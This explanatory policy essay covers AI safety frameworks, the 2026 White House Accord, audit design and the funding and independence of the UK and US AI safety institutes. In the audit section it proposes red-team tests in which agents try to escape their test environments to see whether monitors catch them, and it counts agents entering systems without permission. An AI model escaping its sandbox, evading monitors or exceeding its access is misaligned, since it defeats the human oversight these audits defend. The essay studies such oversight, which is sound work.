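Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023. Its central promise was to stop training more powerful models if the company did not yet have adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with commitments to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

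Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make anyone safer. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and access to the newest models for safety research. A single company is also unlikely to be able to introduce the strongest safeguards by itself, such as those needed to stop a hostile government from stealing a model.

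This is the same race that leads two developers to release untested models, and the argument has some force. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A pledge to pause is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when companies are most tempted to skip safeguards. If a company can withdraw the pledge at that point, outsiders cannot rely on it.

The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". All four had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, but a company can technically keep that promise by raising its thresholds.

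Existing law would not have prevented the change. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, but requires it to publish any materially changed version within 30 days and justify the change. SaferAI found that companies often revise their frameworks without explaining what has changed or why, and this requirement would at least help with that.

Companies also sometimes pause without a firm pledge to do so. OpenAI, one of the developers that had softened their promises, paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Whether a company has pledged in writing to pause is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it will.

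### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
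2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that someone deals with the problems they find.

This corrects one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because an outside auditor now has to check the company. In other ways the Accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. None of its four layers requires a company to set thresholds, publish a framework or stop work on a dangerous model. The government does not choose the auditor, and there is no common testing method. Since the auditor reports to the company's own board, the public may never see the results.

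There is also no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump has called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories accepted that its measures might become law "over time". Congress is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements. Even without that law, the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against false business claims, might bring a case against a company that falsely advertised its compliance, but the penalty would be for deceiving customers, not for having an unsafe model.

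The Accord also asks its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could create problems under competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between companies to slow AI development.

Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on putting the Accord into practice, according to Stan. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the dates the companies accepted at a White House meeting in December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will monitor their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting. An auditor could therefore be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.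 Setting dates still helps, as the rush of frameworks before the Paris summit suggests. In January, anyone will be able to see whether the six companies have named an auditor.

### What audits would have to show

There is plenty of evidence that companies adopt AI codes of conduct, but much less that the codes change what companies do. The evidence of changed behaviour consists mainly of a burst of publishing before a deadline and a survey of Stanford researchers. Nobody has shown that any AI code has reduced harm.

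To check whether a company follows its framework in practice, an auditor would need records of its decisions as well as its policies. Suppose a company made 50 decisions in a year to release a model or use it internally. The auditor could pick 15 at random and check whether staff ran the promised tests, whether they had the results before the decision, and who approved it. A company that tested all 15 models but got six of the results after release would have followed its framework in form only, because those six results came too late to inform the decisions.

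The auditor should also look for cases where the framework changed the decision. If the company did not delay, restrict or alter any of the 50 models because of a test, every model may have been safe, the company may have set its thresholds too high to matter, or managers may have made up their minds beforehand. Comparing draft launch plans with what happened would help to tell these explanations apart, as would records of what the company did before it adopted the code.

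Safeguards need to be tested directly. An auditor could secretly have an agent try to leave its test environment 100 times in different ways and count how often the company's monitors catch it. If the company has promised to catch 99 attempts and catches 80, it has a serious problem, even if its paperwork is good. The auditor should devise the attempts without the company's help, since engineers tend to prepare for the attacks they know about.

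Harm is the hardest to measure, because the disasters that codes are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Auditors would have to count smaller failures, such as an agent entering a system without permission, relative to how much the company uses its agents. Suppose a developer has four such failures in 2026 and eight in 2027. If its agents worked five times as many hours in 2027, the rate of failure fell by 60% even though the number of failures doubled. Every company would need to define a failure in the same way, and auditors would have to search the logs themselves. Otherwise, companies that reported their failures more fully would appear more dangerous.

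Even a falling rate would not prove that the code was responsible, since models and monitoring tools might have improved anyway. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500m in revenue, so researchers could compare companies just above that line with similar ones just below it. But there are probably too few developers near the line for a firm answer, and smaller companies may copy the larger ones. Introducing a new duty at different times for different companies might be a better test. For example, half the signatories of a future code could start monitoring whole tasks in January and the other half in July, while auditors counted failures in both groups from the previous year onwards. The difference between the groups in those six months would give a rough estimate of the duty's effect.

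## Whether public bodies can stay expert and independent

Officials who fund safety research, watch for new dangers or check companies' promises need a public body that understands frontier AI and can publish unwelcome findings. Britain's AISI is now well established in government, but US CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

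### Staff and budgets

AISI has almost six times US CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer counted $15m for US CAISI and the Associated Press counted $10m. Both imply that AISI has between $80m and $90m a year. They also imply that AISI has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing power, grants or better pay.

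The American team is small, but Transformer describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Losing one person badly hurts a team that size, and replacements are hard to find. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wants them to come for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers. This would keep the centre's knowledge up to date, but a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI afterwards has a reason not to annoy it.

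Companies' safety documents give some idea of what each body achieves. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by US CAISI. But this may understate US CAISI's work, since in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

### What a fully equipped American body would cost

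US CAISI had about $15m in the 2026 financial year. Congress provided $10m, and the rest was half of a two-year $10m loan from a federal technology fund. The President requested $27m for 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26m a year and a fully equipped one $84m.

To reach these figures, its researchers listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given US CAISI. They estimated how many people each task needed by talking to staff at AI testing organisations and comparing the results with bodies such as AISI. They assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gave about $350,000 per person. They then added percentages for overheads, contracts and computing.

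| Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
| Designing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Running tests and following AI progress in other countries | $13.7m |
| Sharing results and working with industry and international standards bodies | $10.2m |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32m |
| Total | $84m |

At $350,000 each, the first four rows would pay for about 150 people.

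The institute openly campaigns for more funding, and some of the people it consulted work in a field that would benefit. Part of the $84m would go to non-safety work, such as promoting American standards abroad. But two of its assumptions seem to underestimate costs. It expects many tests to last for years before they need major changes, whereas AISI's hardest hacking tasks became too easy once Mythos Preview completed them all. It also allows 8% for computing, which comes to less than $6m a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic probably spends on computing for safety research.

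Pay affects the total cost most, because the researchers calculated almost every other cost as a percentage of pay. If the centre had to pay 50% more to attract good people, the total would rise to about $126m.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks US CAISI will eventually need about $100m a year. The centre received $10m in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55m on AI research, including "up to" $10m for the centre (Federal Budget IQ).

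In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to give the centre a legal basis and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the figure to $100m. According to Transformer, House rules capped the authorisation at $20m.

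The 2027 financial year began in October without a full-year budget. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its Commerce Department bill in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills on 12 November. Later that month Congress had still not agreed on overall spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. If lawmakers repeat the 2026 figure, US CAISI will have a third less money than last year, because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026.

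### What testers can see and what they cannot demand

AISI and US CAISI test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Their testers can give a model dangerous tasks, try to get round its safeguards and tell the company what they find. They cannot make the company hand over a model that it uses only internally, records of what its agents have done, or the results of its own failed tests. The European Commission can demand documents from developers, but neither institute can.

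Records matter more now that models act as agents. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of a flight-booking agent would check only whether it had made the right booking. A tester who never saw the agent's steps could miss a huge mistake, such as the agent paying with another customer's card.

Even good access does not mean that anyone will act on the findings. US CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before export controls took it offline in June 2026, but Transformer found that its work had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. AISI has closer links to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, so a worrying result can reach him quickly. But her advisory role also ties her to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

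In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, which he later wanted the law to require. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could examine unreleased models, read agents' records and check whether managers had the test results before making a decision. If a company used a new model internally for four months and gave outside testers access for the last 30 days before release, those testers would miss the first three months, while embedded evaluators would be there throughout.

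The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit independent evaluation firms' access or do without their evaluations. An embedded evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may see more than a government tester but be less free to talk about it. Evaluators would be more independent if someone other than the company chose them and if they could report a serious danger to the government without asking the company first.

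Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, wonders what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators. One answer is that officials could check the evaluators' work and run the tests that require secret knowledge of weapons.

### Company money in public programmes

OpenAI's £5.6m gift to Britain's Alignment Project would pay for about 12 average-sized grants. Anthropic also donated to the fund, and a Google DeepMind scientist sits on its advisory board, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI, which runs the fund, therefore takes gifts from two companies whose models it tests.

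The new AI Biosecurity Lab relies more heavily on companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300m of "government funding and company commitments", but two-thirds of this is the maximum value of credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). If its scientists build their tools around these companies' models, the lab may face a large bill when the credits run out.

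The conflict of interest is less direct here than at AISI, because the lab's job is to detect biological threats rather than evaluate AI models. It would become direct if the lab found that a donor's model was helping people make pathogens.

There is a good case for taking AI companies' money. The companies create some of the risk, so it is fair for them to pay for part of the research into it. The lab needs the best models, which only a few companies make. Without company gifts, the Alignment Project would have had to reject more proposals that its reviewers liked.

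The sums are also too small to give donors much power over AISI. OpenAI's gift was less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget, and AISI could operate without it. Losing access to OpenAI's models would be far worse, because AISI could no longer do much of its job. A company that wanted better test results would therefore have more leverage if it threatened to withdraw access rather than funding.

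There is no public evidence that a company has made either threat or influenced a grant. AISI has published a warning about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found weaknesses in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies support its fund. But donors could still have a less visible influence if researchers avoided subjects that might upset them.

People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs and publicly praised the new lab, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026; the sums are in pounds, not euros). His move gives Anthropic someone who knows how the British government makes decisions, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

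Several safeguards would cost little. The Alignment Project could stop letting company donors score applications. Governments could publish the terms of every gift, limit the share that any one company provides, and make officials wait before they join a company whose models they have tested. A laboratory that depends on credits would be wise to keep some cash for rival models so that its scientists can switch. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be better still, because a company could not withdraw its money after a critical report.

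The United States may soon need similar rules. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including US CAISI's. The Institute for Progress supports the idea but thinks Congress should still pay for the centre's core work.

### Political pressure and changes of leader

In the United States, the publicly known interference has come from the government rather than from companies. In April 2026 the White House removed US CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The ban on publishing assessments followed in June, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports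 had stopped. By contrast, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to the Associated Press, officials at the centre were being asked to report informally to a White House office.

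Supporters of the move hope it will bring US CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Their hope is reasonable, since the centre had little influence where it was. But testers who answer to the President's advisers will find it hard to publish anything that contradicts the President.

Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, because a president alone could not repeal the law. It would not guarantee a director, an adequate budget or freedom to publish. The Pentagon's futures committee had a legal deadline too, but there was no visible sign that it started on time. To protect the centre's findings, Congress would also have to set a fixed term for the director and require publication within, say, 60 days, with any secret details removed.

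AISI has no statutory basis either. Ministers changed its remit in 2025 with an announcement, and could do so again. Political support has protected it so far. A Conservative government created it and a Labour government has kept and expanded it, but nothing obliges the next government to do the same.

### What the midterm elections could change

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and wants much stronger AI laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need the votes of about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican members of the House.

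Those numbers make a strict AI law unlikely while President Trump opposes one. Funding for US CAISI is a more realistic aim. Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee voted for Obernolte's bill, and Kratsios has agreed that the centre could use more resources. Lawmakers could also put the money into a bill that the President would find hard to reject, such as the one that keeps the government open. But if the outgoing Congress does not pass Obernolte's bill before it ends in January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

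The new majority can also hold hearings without the President's agreement. Committees could ask why US CAISI stopped publishing, and require company staff to testify under oath about undisclosed tests. The administration may try to slow the hearings. According to Defense Daily, the President has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information, and several AI companies have government contracts.

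### Agencies, auditors and universities

A statutory agency with the power to demand models and records would solve the access problem. Lawmakers have discussed moving US CAISI out of NIST, either to become a separate agency within the Commerce Department or to join the Department of Energy, which has classified knowledge of weapons and its own supercomputers. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. But an agency would still compete with AI companies for staff, and a president could still appoint a weak leader.

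Private auditors can pay higher salaries than public bodies, but the companies they examine are also their customers. Bond-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have US CAISI license and oversee the auditors, and would require each frontier developer to have one. A developer could still ignore its auditor's advice. The government could strengthen this plan by assigning an auditor to each company and paying the auditors from a common fee.

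University researchers are the freest to criticise, and some develop the methods others use. Kapoor, for example, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written a new paper on how to test agents. But these researchers depend on grants and usually cannot test a model until it is public.

None of these can fully replace a government body, because somebody has to handle secret information about weapons and decide which auditors are competent. The most sensible arrangement is probably for a public agency to do this work and check the auditors, while universities look for what the agency and the auditors have missed.

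### Signs of capture or competence

A government could measure its testers' competence by planting faults in a set of models. Suppose it plants 20 and asks AISI, a private auditor and the developer's own safety team to examine the same models. If AISI finds 16, the auditor 12 and the developer 15, AISI is worth its budget, but if AISI finds only eight, it needs better staff or more computing power. The government should repeat the test every year, since a team that did well on chatbots might do badly on agents.

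Even good test reports do little to protect people if they usually arrive after a system is released. The institutes could therefore record when they told a company about each serious fault, when the company fixed it, and whether the fix came before release.

Capture is harder to detect, because an institute under pressure is more likely to publish less than to publish something false. Registering every test before it begins would show which results are missing. Suppose a testing body registers 30 tests and publishes 20 reports, five of them critical. If eight of the ten unpublished results are also critical, that suggests someone is hiding bad news. An auditor with security clearance could read the missing reports and judge whether secrecy was justified. The auditor could also compare early drafts with the published versions and record which company, donor, minister or other party asked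 for each change.
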